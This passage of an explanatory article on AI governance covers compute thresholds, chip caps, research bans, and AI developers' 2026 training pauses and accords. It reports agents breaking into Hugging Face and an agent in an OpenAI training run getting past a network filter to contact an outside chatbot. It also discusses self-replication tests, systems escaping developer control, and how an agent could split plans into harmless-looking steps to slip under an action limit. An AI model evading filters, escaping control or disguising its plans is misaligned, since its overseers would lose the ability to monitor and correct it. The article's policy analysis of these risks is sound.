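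Ord suggests applying the rules to smaller models as well if their developers have trained them to benefit from a lot of inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of nine actions carry very little risk, the regulator might allow ten, and so on. Such a limit would not restrict how far ahead the agent plans, so an agent that plans a thousand steps ahead could still choose ten harmless-looking actions that prepare for the next ten.

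### Software lowers the bar every year

Any threshold set as a number of calculations becomes less strict as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues also assume, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁴ in about four years and 10²² in about eight, few enough for somebody with 16 unmonitored chips to complete in two weeks.

Governments could keep lowering the cap on chips, but not for long. To hold capability constant, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. The coalition would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls.

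The draft treaty therefore also restricts research. It would ban work that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

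That last check would help against expert iteration, in which search produces the training data for the next model. But counting skilled people is a poor way to judge research progress once AI systems do much of the research. A company with a few loyal employees and many chips might make progress that interviews would not reveal, so inspectors would again have to monitor inference.

Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't settle whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. If they can't, a cap on chips would slow research as well. If they can, the cap would delay progress by years rather than decades.

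Sudden advances are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also say their treaty would fail if an entirely different approach succeeded with far less compute, as Byrnes expects. Hardware limits are therefore best suited to the kind of machine Pressman describes, which wins by using more chips.

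### A system that finds its own chips

A limit on the hardware people buy for a system might fail if the system could get more for itself. In RepliBench, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, models could do many of the separate tasks involved in spreading to new computers, including renting servers, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping their copies running.

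Agents have since gone beyond tests of separate skills, and some broke into Hugging Face. Those agents weren't trying to stockpile chips, but Chan and colleagues take the incident as a warning that more capable systems might set up lasting networks outside their developer's control.

Even so, an escaped system would have the same difficulty as a small group with stolen weights. It could probably run a few copies of itself, but a search on the scale of a large data centre needs thousands of chips, and their owners would notice the missing capacity or the bills. Sastry and colleagues don't expect phones and similar devices to be suitable for running the most powerful models. A register of chips and proper identity checks would make it even harder for the system to expand unnoticed.

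These measures help less against a system that stays on its developer's hardware. It already has chips and might use them for a purpose the developer hasn't noticed. Sastry and colleagues warn that models used inside AI companies could be especially dangerous, since they may have access to private code and even their own weights. To reduce this risk, a developer has to know what its own hardware is running.

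### What developers did in 2026

AI companies limited their own use of hardware in 2026 after several incidents with their agents. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) described a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models. The company had also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) announced a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier reinforcement learning environments.

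On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI was pausing all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The pause therefore covered inference with tools, which the legal thresholds leave out and which is how a language model combined with search would act on the world. It also suggests that a company can stop such a system when something has obviously gone wrong.

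The company that decides to pause also decides when to resume. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Semafor had already reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of progress. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to having the evaluators and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV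 Profit reported that it has no legal force.

Neither the pauses nor the accord limited how many chips a company could own. Outside evaluators might at least find out what the chips are used for. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare stronger measures, such as arrangements with data centre operators to pause particular AI research jobs, and ways to check whether companies and countries keep their agreements.

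### Costs, rivals and unused chips

A halt would also delay benefits. Chan and colleagues note that very fast AI progress could bring forward medical cures by years or decades. Scher and colleagues admit that under their treaty the United States would lose its lead, industry and investors would take losses, and inspections might leak secrets. An authoritarian government could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might also use its powers to slow down every company except a favourite.

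Whether these restrictions are justified depends partly on the size of the risk. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% would justify a halt, because industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far less likely disasters. Pressman puts the chance of a paperclip maximiser below 1%. On that estimate, preventing one would bring less than a tenth of the benefit of preventing a 10% risk, while requiring the same restrictions. The treaty would also reduce other dangers, such as the misuse of AI to make weapons, so its supporters needn't agree on how likely a paperclip maximiser is.

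Rivals could soon undo the effect of a limit that only some countries accepted. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside, and might take stronger action to disrupt a project that went ahead anyway.

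Limits could also leave a growing stock of hardware that nobody is allowed to use for training. Suppose large training runs were halted for two years while the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency threefold a year. The first run after the halt could use far more effective compute than the last one before it.

| What keeps growing during the halt | Increase after two years |
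|---|---|
| Chips and software | 98 times |
| Software only | 9 times |
| Neither | None |

In the top row, developers could jump straight to a much stronger system without building the ones in between. Without a halt, they would have reached at least the same level by then, so the pause wouldn't make the final system stronger. But they would lose the chance to see how weaker versions behave. That chance is useful if a crude goal causes obvious trouble early on, but much less useful if the system behaves like the clip-maker and shows nothing unusual until late. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, which would make the jump smaller.

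A halt on chip production would prevent much of the build-up, but a country that broke the treaty could still use the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues estimate that if existing chips and the factories that make them were dismantled, such a country would need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. They decided against dismantling because people would also lose the AI systems they already use.
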